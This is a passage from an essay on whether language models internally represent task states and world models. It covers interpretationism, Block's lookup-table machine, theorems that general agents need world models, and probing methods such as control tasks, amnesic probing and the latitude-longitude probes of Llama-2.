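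Suppose that, in the cup game, crediting the model with "the coin is under A" predicts what it will write next, what it will write after another swap, and which cups it will say are empty if asked. For an interpretationist about this kind of state, that is enough for the model to represent the coin as being under A. Premise 3 is then unnecessary, since it no longer matters what varies inside the model. This is the simplest way to make premise 4 true, and it does so more or less by definition.

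The view is more demanding than it sounds, because a system can fail to be interpretable. Davidson held that error makes sense only against a background of success. On that view, a model that gives legal moves 97.7% of the time is sometimes mistaken about the board, but the errors of a model that scored near chance wouldn't count as mistakes about the board at all. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test of whether a single set of underlying beliefs could make a language model's different outputs predictable. Early models behaved too incoherently for it to be very useful to describe them as having beliefs, while highly capable ones behaved coherently enough.

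Most philosophers nevertheless reject interpretationism as a theory of belief. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that it credits artificial systems with too many mental states. Chalmers says the behaviour-only programmes gradually fell out of favour. They were replaced by approaches like that of David Lewis, who in 1974 gave the interpreter all the physical facts about a person, including those about the brain. A Lewis-style interpreter of a chess model could read its activations.

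Chalmers also keeps the useful part of interpretationism in a view he calls *quasi-interpretivism*. A system has a *quasi-belief* that the coin is under A if its behaviour is interpretable as believing that the coin is under A. This is word for word the interpretationist's definition of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes passages in which Chalmers concedes that quasi-beliefs are "cheap" and that a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map has them.

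Congdon thinks quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are too easy to attribute. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. A prompt that tells a model to play a villain can also reverse its quasi-beliefs at once, which suggests to Congdon that they are only predictions tied to a context. This second objection has force against lasting traits, such as a model's apparent concern for animal welfare, but almost none against task states. The coin's position is supposed to depend on the text, so a model's quasi-belief about it should change when the text moves the coin.

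So quasi-belief suits the cup game rather well. If premise 4 is about quasi-states, the argument succeeds and behaviour is enough. But the conclusion is then a claim about behaviour, and we can learn little from it about the machinery. The Roomba happens to contain a map, for example, but a Roomba that moved in exactly the same way without one would have the same quasi-beliefs.

### Starting from what people can see

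Cappelen and Dever draw a much stronger conclusion from behaviour, that ChatGPT has a mind, without relying on interpretationism. They begin with plain observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They then reach their conclusion through a series of connections that everyone uses with other people, such as that whoever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that whoever knows things has beliefs.

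They think it is a mistake to settle on a theory of understanding first and then check whether a model satisfies it. A biologist can find frogs without a theory of what makes something a frog, and people find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having a Mandarin speaker talk to her. They also claim that humans are superb at detecting minds, are right well over 99% of the time, and rarely mistake a refrigerator for a thinker. On their view, if millions of people talk to a model and judge that it answers them, that is strong evidence that it does.

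This argument is hard to apply to a chess model's representation of the board. Our record of spotting minds comes from people and animals, and Cappelen and Dever admit that one might worry about what exactly we are detecting in those cases. Nobody has a record of judging by feel whether a text predictor keeps track of a bishop. The games from the fine-tuned GPT-2 looked like chess, and one has to check the moves to notice that they stopped making sense. Judging such a model by its behaviour takes a designed test like Toshniwal and colleagues', and the test's reliability depends on how many ways of passing without tracking the board it rules out.

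They also argue that finding an internal mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. Suppose a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought of Aristotle. That wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina. Likewise, a researcher may label an activation "dog snout" because it lines up with snouts, but something further has to make it about snouts. This is a fair warning about probes, but it applies less to interventions, because the previous section's strongest claim already requires that the model use the state, not merely that the state match a label.

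In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object on more practical grounds that methods for looking inside a model are too fragile. Part of their evidence is that, in work on the board game Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the discs as black and white or by whose turn it was. They also argue that probes are too blunt to separate *believing* something from merely *accepting* it, as a lawyer may accept a client's story for the length of a trial. To tell these apart, one has to change the stakes and the setting and observe how the model behaves.

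Supporters of this argument propose studying what a model does across many settings, varying its training and instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the conversation it can see. In a comparison they borrow from neuroscience, nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. It makes sense to ask what the feather contributes only after seeing birds fly and noticing that they flap their wings.

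Friedman and Duede argue that investigation should start with behaviour and that internal methods need it for guidance. They don't argue that behaviour proves what is inside. They set aside whether models have mental states at all and, unlike Cappelen and Dever, allow that internal methods may yield important results. They therefore defend the claim that behavioural evidence is necessary, but premise 4 requires it to be sufficient. Some of their worries also matter less for task states, since it makes no difference to a chess move whether the model believes that the knight is on f3 or merely accepts it.

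Their advice to test a model under small changes of setting is still useful. The best chess model scored 97.7% when asked about the piece the player moved, but 91.9% when asked about any movable piece. Someone who only watched it continue games would have missed this drop.

### Block's machine

In Ned Block's thought experiment, which challenges premise 4, programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. The machine takes what you have typed so far, finds a stored conversation that starts that way, and prints the next line. You could talk to it for an hour without noticing anything wrong. Yet all the intelligence belongs to the programmers, and the machine is no cleverer than a jukebox. If that is right, perfect behaviour is not the same as having a mind, and what happens inside the machine matters.

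The chess version would be a table with a row for every possible game up to a hundred moves. It would answer every question that Toshniwal and colleagues asked. The row being looked up would vary with the position, so premises 1 and 3 are both true of the table. Most people would still refuse to say that it keeps track of a bishop.

One reply is that no such table exists. A conservative count gives 4 × 10³⁵ sequences, so nobody could build the table and no network could contain it, which is the point of premise 2. Cappelen and Dever make a similar reply in general terms. They argue from evidence, and a mere possibility doesn't weaken evidence. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he did it. We already knew that someone could in principle stand there innocently, so that possibility doesn't lower our confidence. A sceptic has to show that language models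 actually lack some feature that matters.

This removes Block's machine as a reason to think that a real chess model is a table, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. The small transformers that Liu and colleagues trained were not tables, but their mistakes suggested that they weren't updating a state step by step either. A shortcut is therefore a plausible explanation of a model's success at a task.

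Block's machine also still poses a problem for premise 4. Anyone who agrees that its table answers perfectly but doesn't represent the state has conceded that "represents the state" means more than "answers correctly", so the premise is false as stated. A strict interpretationist might reply that the table does represent the state, but then "represents" no longer distinguishes a system with an internal board from one without. One could instead repair the premise by adding a condition on how the system produces its answers, but that condition is a claim about the system's internals.

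The argument establishes that the best chess model's outputs track the board in most late-game positions, and that the model does this by some computation that generalises rather than by recall. This is a useful result that doesn't require a probe, but it is weaker than the claim that the model represents the board explicitly. Premise 3 establishes that something varies with the state, but not that anything in particular represents it. A recent theorem about general agents is meant to close that gap by deriving a model of the environment from success at enough tasks alone.

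## What a theorem about general agents proves

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They assume nothing about the agent's internals and extract the model from its choices alone. If the theorem covered a network that plays chess or follows cups, probing it might be unnecessary.

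The best-known opposing view comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that artificial intelligence had foundered on the issue of representation. He proposed building complete but simple creatures and improving them step by step. If such a creature deals with the real world directly, through perception and action, it no longer needs to rely on representations. *Brooks*, a set of University at Buffalo notes on the paper, summarizes his advice as using the world as its own model. For example, a robot that keeps looking at the table doesn't need to store where the cup is. The notes add that representation may still be acceptable for language, reasoning and memory. Brooks remarked, in a passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all.

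In 1970 Conant and Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that the 1970 proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator's policy must be deterministic. A policy that takes the same action in every state is deterministic, but it is hardly a model of the system.

### States, goals and failure rates

The newer theorem describes the environment as a *controlled Markov process*. This is a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible result of each action:

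$$P_{ss'}(a)=\Pr(S_{t+1}=s'\mid S_t=s,\,A_t=a)$$

Together these probabilities make up the *transition function*. In this section, "world model" means an approximation of that function, so it covers how actions change the state but not what the state currently is. The process must be finite, its probabilities must stay constant, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the state at every step.

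A version of the cup game fits this description. The cups are transparent, and an agent has three buttons, one for each swap. The A–B button is worn out, so it swaps the cups only half the time. Three states and three actions give 27 transition probabilities, most of them 0 or 1.

A goal consists of sub-goals, such as pressing a certain button now or getting the coin under B eventually, in a fixed order. A goal can also allow any of several sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which is three for the robot.

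The theorem doesn't require perfection. For a goal ψ, let V(ψ) be the agent's chance of success and V*(ψ) the best chance that any agent could have. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*,

$$V(\psi)\ge(1-\delta)\,V^*(\psi)$$

With δ = 0.5, the agent must succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 20% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 10% of the time.

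### How choices reveal probabilities

One can find out how reliable the agent expects the A–B button to be by offering it a choice between two tasks. In the first, it presses A–C, and then the coin must move at most 12 times in 25 presses of A–B made with the coin under A. In the second, it presses B–C, and then the coin must move more than 12 times in 25 such presses. Once the first press commits the agent to a task, it can only keep bringing the coin back to A, and the worn-out button determines how often the coin moves. The better choice therefore depends only on which result is more likely.

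We can repeat the offer with every limit from 0 to 25. A perfect agent bets on "more than" when the limit is low and on "at most" when it is high. It switches around the median number of moves, which always differs from 25 times the button's true probability by at most one. If that probability is 0.5, the agent switches at a limit of 12 or 13, and dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

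An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but with δ = 0.5, it can choose the less likely task only if that task is at least half as likely as the other. With 25 presses, the switch must then come between 11 and 14, so the estimate is off by at most 0.06.

Richens and colleagues give a bound that holds in general:

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

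The 25 presses correspond to a depth of 51, because it counts one sub-goal for the first press and two for each trial. For a probability of 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. With δ = 0.5, it is √(0.5/25), or about 0.14. These bounds are larger than the errors worked out above because the proof uses a cruder inequality that covers every case.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the error bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the depth, even for agents that usually fail. For an agent with δ = 0.9, the bound is 0.32 at depth 51 and 0.1 at depth 501. When a transition is certain or impossible, the bound is zero, because no agent with δ below 1 will bet on something that can't happen. In the ordinary cup game, where every swap works, a competent agent's choices would reveal the rules exactly.

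Competence at every goal up to depth *n* is a strong assumption, but the proof needs only a small subset of those goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reduces the requirement further, to goals that offer a choice between only two sequences. Suppose a button works with probability 0.3. A perfect agent will prefer betting on three failures in a row (probability 0.343) to betting on one success, but will prefer betting on one success to betting on four failures in a row (0.240). Those two choices show that the button's probability of working is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

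### Agents that break the assumptions

A realistic agent might excel at some goals and fail completely at others, in which case its worst-case δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested this by training agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the extraction still worked. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of maximum depth 10 to 0.031 with depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155.

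The remaining errors seem to come from the agents' own estimates. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 steps give about 100 tries at each. Someone estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries will typically miss by about 0.03, compared with about 0.14 from five tries. So longer goals seem to have brought the extraction close to what each agent had learned.

A weakness of the experiment is that each agent learned an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The extraction method used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that a model can be recovered from choices. It does not show whether an agent built without a model would end up with one.

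*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) supports the result with another version of the theorem. This version uses the average failure rate over the either-or goals instead of the worst-case rate, and it allows the agent to act randomly.

The result depends on long goals. The second theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns *myopic* agents, whose goals must all come true immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no bound on the transition probabilities. Suppose the coin is under A and the goal is to have it under B next. If the agent presses A–B, its choice shows that no other button is better, but not whether A–B works 90% of the time or 20%. In the proof, all the actions have the same effects, so any choice is optimal and any probability from 0 to 1 is compatible with what the agent does.

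### A model in the policy

An agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its action for each history and goal. Richens and colleagues infer that the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model because its policy is a function of those activations, but this inference is much weaker than it appears.

A network handles one goal at a time. When the limit is 12, it only has to choose which way to bet, and its activations don't have to represent 0.5. An experimenter gets that number by collecting the bets for all 26 limits and finding where they switch. A table could list the right first press for each combination of 27 transitions and 26 limits, 702 entries in all, and be paired with a fixed routine for returning the coin to the right cup. It would make the same bets as an agent that understands the buttons, so the method would extract the same model from both. The table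 does store the probabilities in a way, since one could recover them by counting how many of each transition's entries bet each way. But those entries are permanent, like a network's weights, and each run reads only one of them.

The theorem therefore doesn't supply the simple function from activations to state that Li and colleagues' definition requires. *Math for AI safety* remarks that an earlier theorem, about agents that adapt to changes in their environment, "says nothing about how, or whether, that model is represented inside the agent", and the same is true of this one. Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for anything such as planning.

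They do see advantages over probing. Their method works when the weights are private, needs no labelled activations, and avoids the earlier worry that a trained probe might compute the state itself. But an agent with an excellent model might plan badly and fail so many goals that the theorem guarantees nothing, while a probe might still find the model.

The theorem is also compatible with Brooks's view. If a robot built in his style could achieve enough long goals, someone could calculate the transition probabilities from its policy, but the robot might still contain no part that represents them. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot with only a few fixed behaviours.

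### When the agent can't see the state

The larger problem with applying the theorem here is that the agent can see the coin, so it only has to remember what the buttons do, not where the coin went. In a cup text or a list of chess moves, the state is hidden, and the whole difficulty is working it out.

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that see only partial or unreliable observations and may act randomly. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two tasks still gets at least half the best success rate, but its choices reveal nothing, so his version requires δ below one half. Allowing randomness also makes the bound less precise. For a perfect agent at depth 51 and a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

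The result for hidden states is odd because a blindfolded agent in the button game can achieve the goal without ever knowing where the coin is. After its first press, it can push buttons at random, because there is no time limit. Eventually it will have pressed A–B 25 times with the coin under A, and the count of moves will come out just as it would for an agent that could see. The blindfolded agent has to work out which count is likelier, but it doesn't have to notice that it has achieved the goal.

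The extension doesn't show that capable agents keep track of hidden states, because an agent can be optimal at all the goals used in the proof while ignoring everything it observes. Cifuentes also notes that the goals still refer to the true states. If they referred to observations and every state looked the same, the best policy wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from the policy. A penalty for taking too long might also break the result.

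Nayebi comes closer to a theorem about memory. Suppose two cup texts end with the same swap but leave the coin under different cups, and the agent's memory is identical after both. If it has to bet on whether the coin is under A, where it is in only one of the texts, it bets the same way both times and is wrong once. In general, the average failure rate satisfies

$$\bar\delta\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,q\,\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

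where *q* is how often the agent's memory merges two histories and then faces a bet that separates them, and γ is how far the two outcomes' probabilities are from one half. For certain outcomes, γ approaches 0.5 and the bound becomes *q*/2. An agent with an average failure rate of 5% can therefore make such mergers count in at most 10% of cases.

This extends the earlier point about LSTMs to imperfect agents, and it has the same gap, since a complete list of the swaps would count as memory. Nayebi does show that if two agents' memories contain only the distinctions the bets require, and their failure rates approach zero, the memories must be the same up to relabelling. If the bets were only on the coin's current cup, each memory would then be a record of the coin's position. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that nothing extra is stored, which a transformer with the whole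 text in view need not satisfy.

### Next-token predictors

Toshniwal and colleagues' chess model doesn't meet the assumptions of the original theorem. The model continues games but isn't given goals, and it can't see the board. The theorem also requires that earlier states can be reached again, but in chess captured pieces never return. Treating the text so far as the state doesn't help, because the text only gets longer and so never returns to an earlier state.

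There is a more direct route from prediction to a transition function. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains that when a text alternates between observations and actions, next-token prediction has to learn two things, which action comes next and what follows from it:

$$p(o_{t+1},a_t\mid h_t,g)=\pi(a_t\mid h_t,g)\;p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,g)$$

Here *h* is the history, *g* the task, *a* the action and *o* the observation. The last factor is a model of what actions do. For the cup game, one can give a model "The coin is under A. Swap A and B. The coin is now under cup" and read off the probability of "B", without using either-or goals. But Zhu warns that a model that makes plausible predictions can still wrongly predict an action's effects, particularly for unfamiliar interventions or over many steps. Perfect next-token prediction is a stronger assumption,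 and under it one can recover certain hidden automata, as a later section explains.

A language model that follows instructions is a better candidate for theorems about agents, because it takes goals. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved that agents which achieve goals given in language, whatever the task, necessarily have *partial* world models. These cover only the states and actions that matter for achieving what the user wants. In tabletop robotics tasks, partial models narrowed the search for a plan and earned higher rewards than full world models did. To apply the theorem to a particular language model, one would first have to show, by testing its behaviour, that it reliably achieves such goals. The theorem would then support a conclusion about the effects of actions, but showing that the model keeps a record of the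 current state would require a separate argument.

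## What a successful probe shows

A probe tests directly whether the model's activations contain a record of the current state, which the theorems leave open. For the cup game and a GPT-2-style model with 768 numbers per token, a researcher first picks a place to look, such as the output of layer 6 at the full stop after the fifth swap. The researcher then runs 10,000 cup texts through the model and saves the 768 numbers that appear there each time. A short program simulates the game and labels each saved vector with the cup that hides the coin at that point. The researcher fits a classifier to 8,000 of the labelled vectors, without changing the model's weights, and counts how often it predicts the right cup for the other 2,000.

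If the classifier is a linear probe, it has a list of 768 weights *a* and one constant *b* for each cup *c*, and it turns an activation vector *h* into probabilities:

$$\Pr(c\mid h)=\frac{\exp(a_c\cdot h+b_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(a_{c'}\cdot h+b_{c'})}$$

A linear probe that sorts a vector of 768 activations into three classes has 2,307 numbers to fit. When the label is a quantity, such as a latitude, the probe's prediction is a weighted sum of the activations. A small non-linear probe puts a layer of units between the vector and the answer. With 1,000 units it has about 770,000 numbers to fit, and it can compute things that no weighted sum can.

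If the probe names the right cup for 95% of the test texts, where guessing would get 33%, something in the activations correlates with the coin's position. That may still tell us little about the model. The probe may have learned to work out the coin's position itself, the text may have revealed the answer, or the model may never use the information the probe found.

### Control tasks

Five swaps and three starting cups allow only 729 histories. Even if the activations held a copy of the text and no record of where the coin ended up, a probe with 1,000 units could memorize the right cup for every history, using one unit for each. Testing on new texts wouldn't reveal this, because nearly every history appears in the 8,000 training texts.

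Hewitt and Liang (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an older language model built from LSTMs, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. They also made up a *control task*, in which every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it everywhere, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. Since nothing in ELMo's training could have taught it these tags, a probe that does well on them must have memorised which word goes with which tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

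A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, and its accuracy was no longer good evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6, with a score of 97.2% on the real task.

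Hewitt and Liang also probed a common baseline, an untrained network that ran ELMo's basic word vectors through layers with random weights. The linear probe got 96.3% from the untrained network and 96.6% from ELMo's second layer, so by accuracy alone training added almost nothing. But the probe's selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer, which suggests that it relied less on recognising individual words there.

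*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always gets the same tag in a control task, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random tags depend on the word's identity, which a good representation also encodes, so accuracy on the control task depends partly on the representation as well as the probe.

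A control for a task-state probe has to preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising how far along a state is. One of the controls shuffles the labels among states from the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat it. In the cup game, one could label each of the 729 histories with a random cup. A probe with a unit for every history would still succeed. A probe that reads a record of the coin's position would fail, because histories that lead to the same position would have different labels.

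The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that a highly selective probe succeeds because the representation encodes the property. Even if that is right, the network may not have computed the property. If a label is easy to read from the text, a linear probe can read it with high selectivity from any activations that preserve the text.

### Beakers and text adventures

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), the best-known attempt to read a changing situation out of a pretrained language model, ran into this problem. It studies BART and T5, which each have an encoder that reads the whole input at once and a decoder that writes the output. The encoder's vector for an early word can therefore reflect things the text mentions later, which is impossible in a GPT-2-style model.

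Alchemy, one of the two datasets Li, Nye and Andreas used, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions that people wrote for draining, pouring and mixing them. For example, pouring 3 units of red from the third beaker into 1 unit of green in the first, then mixing, leaves 4 units of brown in the first and none in the third. They trained the models further to predict the next instruction, then froze the encoder and trained a linear probe. For each beaker, the probe took the average activation over the words that introduced it at the start of the text. From the encoder's vectors for all the candidate statements, such as "the third beaker has 2 red", it then chose the statement that was true by the end.

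The probe got the final contents right for 75.5% of beakers with T5 and 75.0% with BART. With an untrained network it got 64.9% right, and a rule that nothing ever changes would get 62.7%. It got all seven beakers right in only 14.3% of cases with T5 and 7.6% with BART. The other dataset came from TextWorld, which generates text adventure games where a player opens doors and picks up keys. On that dataset, the probe was right about 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects with T5, against 74.5% with an untrained network.

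Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, analyzed the Alchemy results case by case. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so in 62.7% of cases the correct answer was the initial contents. In another 24.9% the beaker had ended up empty, which can be determined from one instruction, such as "drain the fourth beaker", regardless of what the beaker held before. In the remaining 12.4%, the probe had to combine the initial contents with later changes. It was right in 3.1% of those cases and 86.8% of the others. The TextWorld score also looks less impressive beside a baseline that scores 88.5% by ignoring the game and always giving the most common answer from the training data.

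This shows how little overall accuracy can mean, even with an untrained network for comparison, but it doesn't prove that T5 fails to track beakers. The hard cases also require adding up units and knowing what colour a mixture turns, and Kim and Schuster left open whether the dataset or the model was responsible. They then tested models' answers about objects in boxes, without a probe. A later study, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), argues that such box tests are closer to running a program than to reading a story, so poor scores on them may underestimate models too.

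Besides decoding the model's representations, Li, Nye and Andreas edited them. They took two texts with the same starting contents, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain the second. In the encoder's output for the first text, they replaced the vectors for the words introducing the second beaker with the corresponding vectors from the second text. No real text had produced this mixture, but if the vectors record each beaker's current contents, the decoder should now treat both beakers as empty. After the edit, 75.4% of the next instructions T5 generated made sense for two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. For BART, the figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%.

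Kim and Schuster object that the edited beaker was always empty, so the experiment mainly shows that the word "drain" had affected the vectors for that beaker. That seems right, but the edit also shows that the decoder uses those vectors, which probing alone could not show. Still, the only fact the edit transfers is that a beaker is empty. Repeating it with a beaker that someone had poured into and mixed would be a much better test of whether the vectors represent its contents.

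### Removing the information

A probe can also find information that the network doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained a network to decide whether two random strings of *a*s and *b*s start with the same letter. They inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter in half the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe of the network's vectors still identified which strings contained one considerably better than chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information.

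They found something similar with real language. They trained a network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that knowing the tense couldn't help. A probe could still tell past from present in 82.8% of ordinary sentences, where chance was 50%, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with, since it dropped to about 61% when the vectors started out random.

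One way to find out whether a network uses a piece of information is to take it out. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, the method starts with an ordinary linear probe. If *w* is the direction that the probe reads, scaled to length one, then

$$h' = h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

is the same activation vector with nothing left along that direction. They then train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and continue until a probe can't do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. The rest of the network runs on the cleaned vectors. If its performance drops by more than it does after removing the same number of random directions, it was probably using the information. As a further check, they hand the true labels back to the network and see whether performance recovers.

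Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, uses the information that probes find in it. A probe identified which words start a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the most common answer. When they removed that information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words visible in the input went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Its accuracy on hidden words fell from 57.7% to 56.9%, hardly more than when they removed information at random. Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered accuracy on visible words from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random removal left it at 89.7%. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy had practically no relation to how much BERT relied on the property.

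However, this method can remove most of the information in a vector. Removing the grammatical relations between words took 738 directions, and BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that removing random directions hurt BERT more than removing the relations did. They got cleaner results by removing one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all the others. For the 12 broad parts of speech, this lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9%, while removing 12 random directions changed almost nothing. So BERT does use parts of speech, but removing them seems to lower its accuracy by closer to 7 points than 32.

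In the cup game, suppose that removing whatever the probe reads as the coin's position after the fifth swap cut the final answers to a third correct, while removing random directions didn't lower accuracy. That would be good evidence that the model needed its record of the position. If accuracy didn't change in either case, the conclusion would be weaker, because the model might hold the position in another layer, at another token, or in a form that the linear probe can't read. It might also work the position out again from the swaps. Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries in earlier layers than the one they tested.

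### A map from word statistics

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to look for a literal map of the world in Meta's Llama-2 models. This "world model" is a store of fixed facts, such as where cities are, not a record of a changing situation. But the debate about it applies to any claim based on decoding a model's activations.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" reports on linear probes trained to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from a model's activations at the last token of a name or headline. The data covered 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, as well as works of art, news headlines, and places in the United States and New York City. The probes were scored by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing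 the average scores 0. On names the probes hadn't seen, R² was 0.88 to 0.91 for places around the world, depending on the size of the model, and 0.79 to 0.84 for the year a historical figure died. For places in New York City it was only 0.22 to 0.36. Non-linear probes did little better than linear ones.

Gurnee and Tegmark noted that their probe could produce a map even if Llama-2 had only an on/off feature for each country. The probe could learn to assign each feature that country's latitude and longitude, so the geography would come entirely from the probe. They tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training. Errors roughly doubled but were still far below chance level. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction but not at the right spot. They called this weak evidence that the model itself had learned the geography.

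Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis for world places and historical figures without a language model. He used *static word vectors*, which give every word a fixed list of 300 numbers summarising which other words it often appears near. To represent a name, he averaged the vectors of its words. Probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. One clue to location is that names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west have vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue".

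Llama-2 still scores much higher than the word vectors, and Barenholtz examined the gap. Knowing only which country each place is in, and guessing the average position of places in that country, would give an R² of 0.96. That is higher than Llama-2's 0.91, so Llama-2's score doesn't require anything resembling a map. For years of death, knowing only the century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. Most of Llama-2's advantage over the word vectors comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

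Part of the gap also comes from shared names, since an average of word vectors can't distinguish two towns called Springfield. Barenholtz therefore tried *entity vectors*, which give each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. The table compares them on the places and people that have an entity vector. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller open language model, and GloVe is one of the sets of static word vectors.

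| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death | Median error for years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates and come within 0.02 of Llama-2-7B's on years of death, a difference too small to be reliable. But R² can hide large differences in typical error. For places, the entity vectors' median error is twice Pythia's and three times Llama-2's. The entity vectors also have an advantage, because the researcher has already specified which place or person each one stands for, while a language model has to identify it from the name.

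Llama-2 also orders places within a country better than the static vectors do, though not well. The correlation for latitude is 0.35, against 0.06 for GloVe. Barenholtz considers this advantage small because it adds little accuracy. But he also removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest. R² fell to almost zero, as expected, but the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the activations shared with the word vectors, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore seems to contain some finer geography that neither country labels nor these word vectors explain, though Barenholtz's comparison can't rule out that better word statistics might explain it.

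When he left out whole continents, every probe, including those on Llama-2, did worse than guessing the average position. When he left out whole periods of history instead, the language models kept a small advantage, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, while the word and entity vectors scored below zero.

Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack internal models of the world. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, and he notes that larger ones may contain more than coarse sorting. The entity vectors come from Wikipedia, as does much of the data. Averaging word vectors discards word order, so it probably underestimates what word associations can do. The comparison also doesn't apply to experiments that change a model's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark ran a few of these and found, for instance, that setting a single neuron in Llama-2-7B to different values changed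 the decade the model gave for the release of a song, film or book.

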